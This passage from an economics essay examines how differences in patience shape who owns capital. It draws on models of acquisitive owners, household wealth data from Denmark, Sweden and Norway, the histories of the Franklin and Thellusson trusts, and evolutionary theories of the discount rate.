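| 1 | 4.0% | 66% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 41% | 9% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 25% | 0% |

In Sorger's original version, households consider their effect on the return on capital but not on wages. With one family of each type, the return would be 8.8 per cent and the patient family would own 60 per cent of the capital.

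Market power strongly helps the impatient when there are only two owners, but here it no longer helps them once there are four families of each type, so it matters little in a country with millions of savers. It matters more when the "households" are countries or powerful groups, as Pichler and Sorger suggest, or when a few owners already hold most of the capital.

These calculations assume that each owner chooses a plan at the outset and takes the others' plans as given. In reality, an owner might save less today because it expects a rival to respond by saving more. Pichler and Sorger (2009), in *Wealth distribution and aggregate time-preference*, allowed for such responses and found that less patient households still own wealth in the steady state. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for large owners who become more patient as they grow richer,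 although that kind of patience makes families' wealth diverge when they take the return on capital as given.

### Owners who value wealth for itself

Acquisitive people, who value wealth for its own sake, may want the status it brings or simply enjoy getting richer. Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, adds this motive to Becker's economy. If u_k is the value of owning an extra unit of wealth and u_c the value of consuming an extra unit, a household now keeps its capital constant when

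r = ρ − u_k/u_c.

A household that values owning capital for its own sake saves as if its discount rate were lower by u_k/u_c, the marginal utility of capital divided by the marginal utility of consumption. In the logarithmic version of Suen's model, utility each year is ln c + θ ln k, where c is consumption, k is capital and θ measures how strongly the household values owning capital. The reduction is then θc/k, which is very large for a household that owns little compared with what it consumes, so no household lets its capital run out.

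If everyone has the same taste for wealth, all types own some capital and the more patient own more. With discount rates of 3 and 5 per cent, the less patient household owns about 4 per cent of the capital when θ, the strength of that taste, is 0.01 and 17 per cent when it is 0.05. Suen likewise found that a stronger taste for wealth makes its distribution more equal if the ratio of capital to output stays the same. The taste encourages rich people to accumulate more, but the return on capital must fall to keep that ratio constant, and patient people respond more strongly to the lower return.

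The result is different if only the impatient household is acquisitive. The patient one still needs a return of 3 per cent, and the other will hold some capital at that return even though its ρ is 5 per cent:

| Impatient household's θ | Return | Its share of capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 3.0% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 3.0% | 55% |
| 0.20 | 2.7% | 100% |

If θ is above about 0.16, the acquisitive household pushes the return below 3 per cent, and the patient household sells all its capital. At that θ, the acquisitive household values doubling its wealth as much as consuming 12 per cent more, which is not an extreme taste. In general, an acquisitive household displaces a more patient one if, even when the acquisitive household owns all the capital, its u_k/u_c is larger than the gap between their discount rates.

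Acquisitiveness has to be much stronger to have this effect in an economy without wages. Consumption is then a small fraction of wealth, so θc/k is small too. With a constant return, the best plan is to spend a fraction

ρ/(1 + θ)

of wealth each year, exactly as someone with that lower discount rate would. A person who discounts at 5 per cent outgrows one who discounts at 3 only if θ is above two-thirds. To outgrow a rival who discounts at 1 per cent, a person with a ρ of 3 per cent needs a θ above 2, which means that doubling their wealth is worth more to them than quadrupling their consumption.

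These thresholds assume that the taste for wealth never fades relative to the taste for consumption. Someone who wants a billion pounds for status, but cares only about consumption beyond that, stops behaving like a more patient person once they have it. In a growing economy, a rival with a lower ρ and the same σ would eventually overtake them.

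## Evidence from household wealth and long-lived trusts

Models in which people die, face uncertain wages or pay progressive taxes predict that patient people will own more capital than others, but not all of it. Household data fit this prediction. Patient people are richer on average, but patience explains only part of wealth inequality, and economists disagree about how much. A few funds were also set up to grow for generations, and none of them came to own a large share of a modern economy.

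### Patience and wealth in Denmark

The best direct evidence comes from *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), in which Epper, Fehr and colleagues measured the patience of Danes in an experiment and linked it to official records of their wealth. They invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen at age seven, and 3,620 took part in February 2015.

Participants had ten blocks of points, each worth about $4. They chose how many to cash in after 8 weeks and how many to leave until week 16, when each block would be worth more. They made this choice five times, with increases ranging from 5 to 25 per cent, and a person's patience score is the average share left until week 16. To make the choices matter, the researchers paid each participant according to one decision picked at random from the whole experiment.

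Among people of the same age, those with the highest possible patience score ranked 11.4 percentiles higher in wealth than those with the lowest. The difference was about $33,000, or half the median person's wealth. The most patient third ranked 6 or 7 percentiles above the least patient third in every year from 2001 to 2015. This gap is about as large as the one between the most and least educated thirds, and half as large as the one between people with rich and poor parents.

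Among people whose liquid savings were below one month's income, patience and wealth were unrelated. One would expect this if they could not easily borrow, because someone who has already run down their savings cannot become much poorer by being even less patient.

Researchers cannot assign patience at random, so the wealth gap between more and less patient people might have another cause. Epper and colleagues controlled for 70 variables covering education, income, school grades, parents' wealth, people's own wealth at 18 and attitudes to risk. The gap shrank from 11.4 to 8.5 percentiles. The controls may be inaccurate or incomplete, so Epper and colleagues regard this as only suggestive evidence that patient people are richer because they save more.

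Wealth might also make people patient. To check this, the researchers used a 1973 survey that asked 2,548 people aged about 20 whether they preferred a job with an average salary from the start or one with low pay at first and high pay later. Almost three decades later, those who had chosen the steepest rise in pay ranked 7.7 percentiles higher in wealth than those who had chosen the average salary, or 3.2 percentiles higher after controls. Wealth in middle age cannot have caused answers given at 20, but a comfortable childhood could have, and the records do not identify most respondents' parents.

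The score alone accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in wealth rank. Patience itself may account for more, because five choices about small sums measure it imprecisely. The choices imply average discount rates of 39 to 51 per cent a year, and people who discounted well-being that steeply would hardly save at all. The experiment can therefore rank people by patience, but it cannot measure anyone's ρ. It also provides little evidence about the largest fortunes, since a random sample of 3,620 people would include only about four from the richest 0.1 per cent.

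### Models fitted to the wealth distribution

Another approach is to build a model economy and see how much people's discount rates must differ to produce the wealth inequality we observe. *Sources of U.S. Wealth Inequality* points out that without some such difference, the standard models make wealth little more unequal than earnings.

Krusell and Smith (1998), in *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*, gave each family in their model one of three quarterly discount factors, 0.9858, 0.9894 or 0.9930, equivalent to yearly discount rates of about 5.9, 4.4 and 2.9 per cent. A family kept its discount factor for about 50 years on average, to represent the change from one generation to the next. The Gini coefficient for wealth rose from 0.25 when all families had the same discount factor to 0.82 when they differed, about as high as in the United States.

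Hendricks (2005), in *How Important Is Discount Rate Heterogeneity for Wealth Inequality?*, argued that this large effect comes from leaving out other reasons to save. Krusell and Smith's households never retire, and their spells of unemployment are short. Hendricks added retirement and lasting changes in earnings, which brought the Gini to about 0.70 with everyone equally patient. Letting discount factors vary by 0.3 per cent in either direction then raised it by less than 0.01.

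The differences in that test were too small, because Hendricks applied the 0.3 per cent to yearly discount factors, while Krusell and Smith's quarterly differences add up to about 1.5 per cent a year. But Hendricks also tried differences of 3 per cent a year, and the Gini still rose by no more than 0.02 if parents did not care about their heirs and by 0.08 if they did.

Impatient people in Hendricks's economy save for old age and emergencies, so they are less poor than those in Krusell and Smith's. Since everyone has these extra reasons to save, the average discount rate must be higher for the model to produce a realistic amount of capital. Even the most patient households then have a target level of wealth, beyond which they stop accumulating. When Hendricks removed retirement and most of the earnings risk, small differences in patience raised the Gini from 0.38 to 0.61.

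Hendricks used the way inequality changes with age to estimate how much people differ in patience. Patient people save more for retirement, so differences in patience should make wealth more unequal among older people. In the published version (2007), Hendricks concludes that these differences add about 0.07 to the Gini coefficient and about 4 percentage points to the share of the richest 1 per cent, but the model's figure for that share is still more than ten points too low.

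The effect is much larger if patience runs in families. In Hendricks's earlier version, parents who care as much about their children as about themselves can build a fortune over several generations. If half of all children inherit their parents' discount rate, differences in patience add 13 percentage points to the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth. If nine in ten inherit it, they add 29. Becker's endless family lines are the extreme case, in which every child inherits the parents' discount rate. Hendricks found no reliable evidence on how often children inherit it.

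Carroll, Slacalek and colleagues (2017), in *The distribution of wealth and the marginal propensity to consume*, also estimated differences in patience from American data. When all households in their model had the same discount factor, the richest 1 per cent owned about 10 per cent of wealth, compared with about a third in reality. The model fitted best when quarterly discount factors were spread evenly between 0.980 and 0.993, equivalent to yearly discount rates between about 2.7 and 8.4 per cent. It then came close to the actual shares of all the main wealth groups, although the researchers had adjusted only the average discount factor and the width of the spread.

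| Model | Gini with one discount rate | Gini with different discount rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Krusell and Smith | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Carroll and colleagues | about 0.5 | close to 0.8 |
| Hendricks, parents indifferent to heirs | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Hendricks, parents who care about heirs | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The spread in patience among the households in Carroll and colleagues' model would have a large effect over long periods. The households have logarithmic utility, so if nothing interrupted the process, the most patient family's consumption would grow 15-fold relative to the least patient family's in fifty years. Carroll and colleagues call this spread modest because experiments find much larger differences between people.

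The estimate also depends on σ, because a higher σ slows the divergence in consumption, so it takes larger differences in ρ to produce the same inequality. When Carroll and colleagues raised σ from 1 to 2, the spread in ρ they needed slightly more than doubled.

They do not claim that ρ alone varies this much. In their model, a person's discount factor also stands in for age, expected income growth, investment opportunities, taxes and attitudes to risk. Any inequality that the rest of the model cannot produce is therefore attributed to patience, which helps explain why patience seems so important in simple models and less so in Hendricks's.

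### Discount rates estimated from Swedish savings

In *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (2021), Calvet, Campbell and colleagues estimated patience separately from attitudes to risk and from σ. They sorted Swedish households that owned some risky assets outside their pensions into 4,264 groups by education, year of birth, income risk, initial wealth and initial investments. For each group, they estimated the preferences that best explained how its wealth and its share of risky assets changed between 1999 and 2007.

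In the 2025 revision, the median discount rate is 4.1 per cent a year, the mean is 6.8 and the standard deviation is 7.3. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of groups are much more impatient than the rest. Letting people hold different beliefs about returns did not reduce the estimated differences in preferences. However, the estimates come from the same saving behaviour that they explain, so unlike the Danish experiment, they do not test the theory independently.

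They are relevant to which savers would end up owning most of the capital in a growing economy, where an impatient person with a low σ can accumulate more than a patient person with a higher one. Calvet and colleagues found that impatient groups in Sweden had a weak tendency towards a higher σ, so patience and a low σ tend to favour the same people there.

### Returns, earnings and inheritance

Differences in returns can produce the same distribution of wealth as differences in patience, so data on wealth alone cannot separate the two. In American survey data from 1989 to 2019, Xavier found that average returns rise from 3.6 per cent a year at the 20th percentile of wealth to 8.3 per cent at the 99th. These differences in returns, together with differences in earnings, fully account for the 76 per cent of wealth that the richest tenth own. Edwards (2025), in *Matching Wealth Moments with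 Heterogeneous Returns*, reproduced the American distribution of wealth particularly well with differences in returns alone.

Other studies emphasise earnings or access to good investments. Kaymak, Leung and Poschke concluded that wealth in the United States is concentrated mainly because of large gaps in earnings, and that inheritances and differences in returns together explain about half of what the very wealthiest hold. The richest 1 per cent's share of wealth grew by about 13 percentage points between 1979 and 2015. The model in *Household Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (2026), where only some households can invest in innovative private firms, produces about 9 of those points.

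The most detailed evidence on large fortunes comes from Norway. Hubmer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, followed all Norwegian households from 1993 to 2019. They took the richest 0.1 per cent and calculated how much poorer these households would have been with a typical household's saving rate, returns, earnings or inheritances. The order in which one replaces these items affects the result, so they averaged over every order. This table shows how much each contributes to the gap in wealth at ages 50 to 54:

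| | Saving rate | Inheritance | Returns | Earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of the richest 0.1% | 39% | 33% | 25% | 3% |
| "New Money" | 50% | −1% | 38% | 13% |
| "Old Money" | 31% | 42% | 26% | 1% |

"New Money" is the quarter who started adult life poorest, with debts that on average exceeded their assets. "Old Money" is the quarter who were already among the richest 0.1 per cent in their mid-twenties.

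A household can save most of its income without being unusually patient, so the high saving rates do not by themselves show patience. With logarithmic utility and no wages, an owner with discount rate ρ and return r spends a fraction ρ of their wealth each year and so saves a fraction 1 − ρ/r of their income. If ρ is 3 per cent, an owner who earns a 4 per cent return saves a quarter of their income, while one who earns 9 per cent saves two-thirds. In Norway, average returns ranged from 1.4 per cent a year in the poorer half of the population to 9.1 per cent in the richest 0.1 per cent.

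Hubmer and colleagues also tested a model in which discount rates differ. It matched how concentrated wealth is but not how people become wealthy, because its large fortunes accumulate over generations, whereas real New Money accumulates within half a lifetime. Models based on returns or bequests alone had the same problem. The only model that fitted the data combined entrepreneurs of differing ability with a desire to save that grows with wealth, much like that of the acquisitive owners described earlier.

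The evidence therefore suggests that patience matters more for whether an ordinary household has savings than for who becomes extremely rich. This is consistent with Becker's theorem, which concerns family lines whose discount rates never change. Most people's savings have had only a few decades to diverge, and returns, earnings and inheritance can easily outweigh patience in that time.

### Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia

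Trusts and foundations can outlive their founders by centuries, and their rules can forbid spending. They should therefore resemble the theory's patient owner more closely than families do.

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to grow for two hundred years. The cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to young married tradesmen who had completed an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years. At the end of that period, the city and state would divide the proceeds.

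| | Franklin's plan | Boston | Philadelphia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1790 | $4,400 | $4,400 | $4,400 |
| About 1890, before the withdrawal | $580,000 | $390,000 | $90,000 |
| 1990 | $18 million | nearly $5 million | about $2 million |

The plan's figures are converted from pounds to dollars at the rate of Franklin's day. In the first century, Boston's fund grew by about 4.5 per cent a year and Philadelphia's by about 3 per cent. Some borrowers defaulted, and fewer people qualified for loans as factories replaced apprenticeships. Boston's managers moved much of the money into other investments, which helped their fund grow faster.

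Franklin's plan was extremely patient, but it fixed the funds' return at 5 per cent a year, below the growth rate of the American economy. Between 1790 and 1990, output rose from about $190 million a year to about $6 trillion, or by 5.3 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. Even a fund that earned 5 per cent every year and never spent or lost anything would have shrunk by almost half relative to output.

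If a city had instead earned 8 per cent a year, roughly the long-run return on American shares, and spent nothing, its £1,000 would have grown to about $21 billion by 1990, still only about a thousandth of American household wealth. Few investors in 1790 could have earned such a return reliably, since many early banks and canal companies failed.

### Legal limits on patient funds

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant and banker, made a similar plan for his family. When he died in 1797, he left his wife and children comparatively small sums and put about £600,000 and some land into a trust. The trust was to reinvest all its income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died, and then divide everything among the senior male heirs of his three sons. The last of these descendants died in 1856. At 5 per cent a year, £600,000 would have grown to almost £11 million by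 then.

The family challenged Thellusson's will, but the House of Lords upheld it in 1805. The heirs received little more than he had left. The will required the trustees to buy land, which yielded a low income, and decades of legal disputes and management costs consumed much of the rest.

Parliament had already passed the Accumulations Act of 1800 to prevent imitators. The Act allowed a trust to reinvest its income for only a limited period, such as the founder's lifetime or 21 years after the founder's death. At 5 per cent, money grows almost threefold in 21 years and 18-fold in the 59 years that Thellusson's trust lasted.

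These limits are now weaker. Since 2010, new private trusts in England and Wales have been able to reinvest their income for up to 125 years, long enough for a fund earning 5 per cent a year to grow more than 400-fold. Charities there still face a limit of 21 years or the founder's lifetime. Several American states allow private trusts to last for ever.

American foundations can also last for ever, but since 1969 the law has required them to spend a minimum amount each year. Congress introduced the rule partly because some donors used foundations to keep control of family firms while giving little to charity. A foundation that earns 6 per cent after inflation and spends today's minimum, about 5 per cent of its assets a year, grows by only about 1 per cent a year, more slowly than most economies.

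Foundations sometimes spend more than the law requires. The Ford Foundation spent more than its income in the 1960s, then lost heavily when share prices fell in 1973 and 1974. Its assets shrank from about $4 billion to less than $2 billion in around ten years.

The theory concerns owners who earn the same return as everyone else, spend a smaller fraction of their wealth and continue indefinitely. None of these cases meets all three conditions, so none refutes the theory. Franklin's loans earned too little, Thellusson's trust had an end date and foundations must spend. Two centuries is also too short a test for owners who start with a tiny share of all wealth.

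The history gives more reason to doubt that a patient fund could grow in practice as the theory predicts. Governments set the rules of ownership and may change them when a fund becomes large or seems likely to. Parliament passed the Accumulations Act only three years after Thellusson's death, when his trust had barely begun to grow.

Medieval monasteries came much closer to owning most capital. They received gifts of land for centuries, and Church law made it hard for them to sell any, so their holdings grew even without much saving. In 1279 Edward I banned further gifts of land to the Church, partly because lords collected dues when an heir inherited land, and Church land never passed to an heir. Donors could still give land if they obtained a royal licence, and by the 1530s religious houses owned around a quarter of England's landed wealth. Henry VIII closed them between 1536 and 1540 and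 took their land, most of which the Crown later sold.

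## Which discount rates biological evolution favours

Some writers, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describe the growth of patient owners' share of wealth as natural selection. In biology, natural selection depends on numbers of descendants and does not favour the lowest discount rate, because organisms that delay reproducing fall behind rivals whose offspring are already reproducing. Most estimates of the rate that leaves the most descendants fall between zero and a few per cent a year.

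### Why later births count for less

Consider a lineage of women who pass on their habits unchanged to their daughters. Let s(t) be the share of newborn girls who live to age t, and b(t) the number of daughters a woman has at that age. The births in year T come from mothers of all ages, so

B(T) = Σ s(t) b(t) B(T − t).

If births grow at a steady rate n, then t years ago there were e^(−nt) times as many as now. Dividing by B(T) gives the Euler–Lotka equation:

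Σ e^(−nt) s(t) b(t) = 1.

Each pattern of births and deaths implies one growth rate n, and the lineage with the highest n eventually outnumbers the others. In a lineage that grows at 1 per cent a year, a child born 30 years later counts e^(−0.3) times as much, or about 26 per cent less. Selection therefore favours a 30-year delay only if it brings at least 35 per cent more births.

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who was not related to Irving Fisher, compared a birth to a loan of life, which the child repays by having offspring. The economist Jason Collins (2013) quotes the passage in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*. In this comparison, the growth rate n is the interest rate at which the repayments exactly cover the loan. Fisher also noticed that populations seldom grow as fast as money earns interest, even where land is plentiful.

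Mortality adds to the discount, because a woman who postpones a birth may die first. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, show this with an organism that can breed at two ages and has a fixed stock of food, I, to divide between them. If it eats x at the first age, it has u(x) offspring then. It survives to the second age with probability p and has u(I − x) offspring there. When the population grows by a factor λ from one age to the next, the lineage that grows fastest is the one that maximises

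u(x) + (p/λ) u(I − x).

The discount factor is p/λ, so the discount rate equals population growth plus mortality.

Suppose the two ages are 20 and 40, mortality between them is 1.5 per cent a year, and births rise with the square root of food. There is enough food for the best lineage to grow at 1 per cent a year. Lineages that divide their food according to different discount rates then fare as follows:

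| Discount rate on later births | Lineage's yearly growth | Size after 1,000 years, compared with the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.89% | 35% |
| 1% | 0.96% | 69% |
| 2.5% | 1.00% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.92% | 45% |
| 10% | 0.60% | 2% |

In Becker's economy, a household with the discount rate in the first row would end up with all the capital. Here, a lineage with that rate saves too much food for an age that a quarter of its women never reach, and a lineage that discounts at 2.5 per cent outcompetes it.

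These rates apply to births, while ρ applies to well-being. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, connect the two by arguing that people inherit tastes for food, shelter and status, which used to lead to births. People with these tastes need not think about births. If births at each age depend mainly on consumption at that age, the same discounting applies to consumption. The connection is less simple if, for example, food eaten at 15 affects births at 25.

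If mortality rises by one percentage point at every age and fertility stays the same, population growth falls by one point. The sum of the two does not change, so under Robson and Samuelson's formula the discount rate that selection favours does not change either. A dangerous environment therefore makes people more impatient only if it changes fertility or harms some ages more than others.

Over most of prehistory, population growth must have been extremely slow. At 1 per cent a year, a population of two would grow to eight billion in about 2,200 years, and humans and their close ancestors have existed for nearly two million years. The long-run average growth rate n was therefore almost zero, which leaves mortality as the main reason to discount one's own future.

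### Saving for children and grandchildren

A parent's death matters less if the savings go to children. Hansson and Stuart (1990) modelled this case in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, with a population that grows until the environment can support no more people. They found that selection favours people who follow the golden rule, saving the amount that gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption per head. Such people value the well-being of an average person in any later generation as much as that of an average person today.

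As Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving*, this implies a discount rate equal to the long-run population growth rate, n. In a growing population, more descendants share what a parent leaves, so the inheritance must grow at rate n to keep the amount per descendant constant. With a constant population, the discount rate is zero.

Even in the most patient result in the biological literature, selection limits how much a lineage saves. In the economy where output per head is k^0.3 and the population is constant, households with a ρ of 3 per cent consume 1.43 a year on average. If they followed the golden rule, saving until the return on capital fell to zero, they would own about twice as much capital and consume 1.51. If they saved until capital per head reached 20, they would consume only 1.46, because they would need so much of their output to replace worn-out machines. A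 lineage that saved this much would own more capital but could feed fewer people than one that followed the golden rule.

In Hansson and Stuart's model, children are genetically identical to their parents. In 1994 the anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, took account of the fact that a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. Suppose that a woman of 29 can give up some food so that her newborn daughter will have more at the same age. A rare gene that makes her do this has only a one-half chance of being present in the daughter. It spreads only if the daughter's gain is at least twice the mother's loss, or more than twice if the population is growing. With an interest rate i and a generation of T years, the gene breaks even when

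½ e^(−nT) e^(iT) = 1, or i = (ln 2)/T + n.

Rogers took a generation length of 28.9 years from the population of Taiwan in 1906 and set n to zero, which gives a discount rate of about 2.4 per cent a year. Saving for a grandchild gives the same rate, because relatedness falls to a quarter while the delay doubles. Rogers thought this rate agreed well with long-term interest rates after inflation.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also called *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, showed that Rogers's figure does not follow. His formula requires the mother to be indifferent between keeping a little more food and saving it for her daughter. A mother of 20 who saves for her newborn's twentieth birthday would be indifferent at an interest rate of 3.5 per cent, and a mother of 30 who saves for her newborn's thirtieth at 2.3 per cent. No single rate makes both mothers indifferent,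 so the formula's condition does not hold for most mothers.

Robson and Szentes constructed an example in which relatedness alone does not determine the return a mother needs before she saves food for her daughter. With a constant population, mothers save nothing for the time when a daughter will be as old as they are now, unless stored food at least doubles in between. They do save for newborns, who eat the food at a younger age. The return at which saving for a newborn breaks even also depends on how much an extra meal improves survival at the mother's age and at the age when the child eats it.

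According to the comment, Rogers also valued children incorrectly. He used Ronald Fisher's measure, which counts a person's expected future births and treats all newborns as alike. But daughters who receive more food from their mothers are more likely to survive, so they are worth more to the lineage than sisters who receive less. In the example, mothers who valued children by Rogers's measure would save too little. Rogers also left out the chance that a daughter dies before the savings reach her.

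Robson and Szentes accept that relatedness affects saving and that biology can help explain discounting, but they reject deriving a particular interest rate from the fact that parent and child share half their genes. In their later model with Iantchev, sexual reproduction may make people more patient. Each parent divides food between its newborns and its own survival. Because a child carries only half of the parent's genes, the parent keeps more food for itself than an asexual parent would. This makes it more likely to survive to the next year, so it has more reason to care about that year. Half relatedness reduces the value of feeding a child equally this year and next, so it does not directly make food this year worth more than food next year.

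### How discounting should change with age

Rogers also calculated how people should discount over shorter periods, using births among Mormons in nineteenth-century Utah and a standard table of death rates. He assumed that a future benefit would go to the person or to a descendant, whichever made it most valuable. On that assumption, a woman of 20 should discount a gain in survival at about 5.9 per cent a year for the first five years, 5.0 per cent for the next five, 1.2 per cent for the third five and 0.7 per cent for the fourth. A gain that arrives when she is 40 is therefore worth about 53 per cent of the same gain at 20.

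A woman's discount rates are high in early adulthood because her remaining capacity to have children declines. By her thirties, she probably has children who could use the benefit instead. The curve hardly changed when Rogers reduced life expectancy to 20 years or raised it to 80, since a constant population with more deaths must also have more births. He concluded that young adults should be the least patient, and cited their high crime rates and experiments in which students discount steeply.

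Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured everything in energy, which an organism can use to grow, to stay alive or to reproduce. An adult's discount rate then has three parts:

mortality + population growth + the rate at which a birth becomes more costly in energy.

If mortality is 2 per cent, the population is constant and the energy cost of a birth rises by 3 per cent a year, an adult discounts at 5 per cent. Mortality and the rate at which the energy cost rises both eventually increase with age, so older adults should be less patient than younger ones.

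Food at age six is worth more to a child than food at age seven because a bigger body can gather more food and so grow faster, much as capital earns a return. This return is high after birth and falls as the child approaches its adult size. Mortality and population growth don't directly affect the trade-off, because the child has to survive both years to have offspring and will have none before maturity, whichever year it gets the food.

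Chu and colleagues therefore expect discount rates to be U-shaped over a lifetime, with the lowest rates around maturity or slightly later, roughly the ages at which Rogers expects the highest. The two results concern the value of different things, since Rogers compared gains in survival and left out growth and the energy cost of births. Chu and colleagues add that food from parents and other adults should flatten the curve, because it lets hungry children eat now at the expense of adults who need the food less.

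The model by Robson and colleagues gives another reason for impatience in young adults. If a parent gathers more food each year than the last, next year's newborns will be better fed than this year's, so an extra meal does more good this year. In later life, when parents gather less each year, the effect reverses, and old people may be more patient than their mortality would suggest.

### Disasters that strike everyone

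All these calculations treat deaths as independent, so in a large population about the same share of people dies every year. Robson and Samuelson asked what happens when droughts, epidemics or hard winters kill many people at once.

Shared risk slows growth. If a population doubles in good years and halves in bad ones, and the two are equally common, its average growth factor is (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25. Yet in the long run it does not grow at all, because each bad year cancels a good one. More generally, if a fraction S₁ of people survive in good years and S₂ in bad ones, q is the share of good years, and each survivor has x offspring, the long-run growth rate is

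q ln(S₁x) + (1 − q) ln(S₂x).

This is always less than ln(Sx), where S is the average survival rate.

Robson and Samuelson proved that disasters which are equally deadly at every age do not change the best trade-off between early and late births. Such disasters remove the same fraction of every lineage, so they do not affect which one is ahead. The lineage that grows fastest between disasters wins, and to do so it has to discount at a rate suited to the years between them.

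Suppose that in normal years the population grows by 2 per cent and mortality is also 2 per cent. About once in fifty years, a disaster kills 63 per cent of the population, which is just enough to keep its size constant in the long run. Selection then favours a discount rate of 4 per cent. An observer who added long-run growth, which is zero, to normal-year mortality would predict 2 per cent, and one who also counted disaster deaths in average mortality would predict about 3.3 per cent.

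Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, gives an extreme case in which a population each year either doubles or is wiped out. If everyone dies, nobody's discount rate matters, so only the years of doubling count. People should then discount very steeply, even though the expected size of the population never changes.

Hunter-gatherer populations today often grow by more than 2 per cent a year, although long-run growth in prehistory was close to zero. Robson and Samuelson mention two explanations that others had suggested: today's groups may be unlike those of the past, or ancient populations may have grown at similar rates between occasional collapses. Only the second would help to explain impatience.

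Discount rates can also change with age if disasters affect some ages more than others. Robson and Samuelson found that these rates fall with age if survival at each age varies by about the same amount and the variations are not perfectly correlated. But when they let disasters affect newborns differently depending on their parents' age, the rates rose instead. The level of discounting is therefore a more robust result than how it changes with age.

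The importance of shared risk is still disputed. According to *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025), Robatto and Szentes showed in 2013 that the difference between shared and individual risk disappears in continuous time if birth and death rates do not depend on age. Robson and Samuelson replied in 2019 that the difference generally returns when these rates vary with age, as they do in humans, though shared risk is not always the worse of the two.

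### Predicted and measured impatience

The predictions are lower than most measurements, but the measurements also differ widely:

| Basis | Yearly discount rate |
| --- | --- |
| Hansson and Stuart, with prehistoric population growth | about 0% |
| Population growth plus hunter-gatherer mortality | 1–4% |
| Rogers's formula | 2.4% |
| Example with a disaster every fifty years | 4% |
| Swedish households' savings, median | 4.1% |
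| High estimates cited by Robson and Samuelson | 12–20% |
| Choices in the Danish experiment, averages | 39–51% |

Mortality among hunter-gatherers ranges from about 1 per cent a year at age ten to 4 per cent at sixty. The median discount rate estimated from Swedish savings is just above this range, so if those data are the better guide to how people discount, there is little discrepancy to explain. Robson and Robalino likewise think the theory can account for moderate modern estimates. The theory cannot account for rates of 40 or 50 per cent, because a lineage that discounted births that steeply would put almost nothing aside for a second child.

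The experimental rates are probably a poor measure of ρ, because choices between sums of money also depend on market interest rates and on people's circumstances. Someone who takes $40 now over $50 in two months may doubt that the $50 will come, or may need the $40 for rent.

Experiments also find that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones, which leads them to reverse their plans. A person might prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30, but then take the £100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Rogers's rates also fall with delay, but they produce no such reversals because they depend on a person's age at the time of the reward. A woman weighs a benefit at 40 against one at 41 in about the same way whether she is 20 or 39.

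Other biological models do allow reversals. Sozou in 1998, and later Dasgupta and Maskin, started from the risk that food will disappear before an animal can eat it, for instance because a rival takes it. An animal that does not know how large this risk is should discount later delays less, because food that has lasted a month is probably at low risk. Robson and Samuelson object that these models assume evolution maximises total consumption regardless of timing, although earlier births are worth more. They also think a preference for early rewards should be distinguished from doubt about whether a reward will arrive.

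### Crops, wills and thrift

Patience can also spread because children copy their parents or because families learn what works. In *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (2016), Oded Galor and Ömer Özak argued that people became more patient where farming rewarded patience. Planting a crop means giving up food or effort now for a harvest months later, and this sacrifice brought the greatest return where the land could produce the most calories. They found that people whose ancestors came from such regions score higher today on survey measures of long-term orientation.

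To separate the effect of crops from other features of a region, they used the exchange of plants between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which raised potential yields more in some places than in others. They also studied the children of immigrants, who live under the same institutions as their neighbours but inherited a different culture. This is good evidence that crop yields influenced attitudes, but the surveys do not measure ρ, and the results do not show how much of the influence was genetic.

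Hansson and Stuart had suggested a different geographical pattern, in which harsh environments select for work and saving. They thought this might explain why regions with cold winters were the first to escape subsistence living. Collins finds this hard to reconcile with history, because the theory links saving to thinly populated land and some of those regions later became crowded. He suggests the first settlers might have developed these preferences and passed them on.

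Wills from England around 1600 show that rich men left about twice as many surviving children as poor men. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark argued that the traits that had made these families rich, including patience, therefore spread through the population, by upbringing or perhaps by genes. He saw a sign of this in interest rates, which fell from about 10 per cent in the Middle Ages to 4 or 5 per cent by the eighteenth century.

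Critics doubted that the traits could persist long enough. Deirdre McCloskey pointed out that children of exceptional parents tend to be closer to the average, so an advantage in thrift would mostly fade within a few generations. Interest rates may also have fallen because lending became safer. Even if Clark is right about England before 1800, patience spread there only because wealth brought more surviving children. In the nineteenth century, richer English families began to have fewer children than poorer ones, which would have removed this advantage.

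### How capital and genes multiply

The market and biological results differ because capital and genes multiply in different ways. When Ruth saves a pound, she keeps control of it and everything it earns, and she manages it all with the same discount rate ρ. With a constant return, the less someone consumes, the faster their capital grows, so the most successful accumulator would consume almost nothing.

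An organism cannot spread its genes just by saving, because it has to use food and time to produce young. A growing child comes closest to Ruth, since it turns food into a body that can gather more food, but a lineage whose members only grew and never bred would die out. A parent that reproduces sexually also passes only half of its genes to each child, so even a very patient parent may have impatient children.

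## The argument that patient values will govern the future

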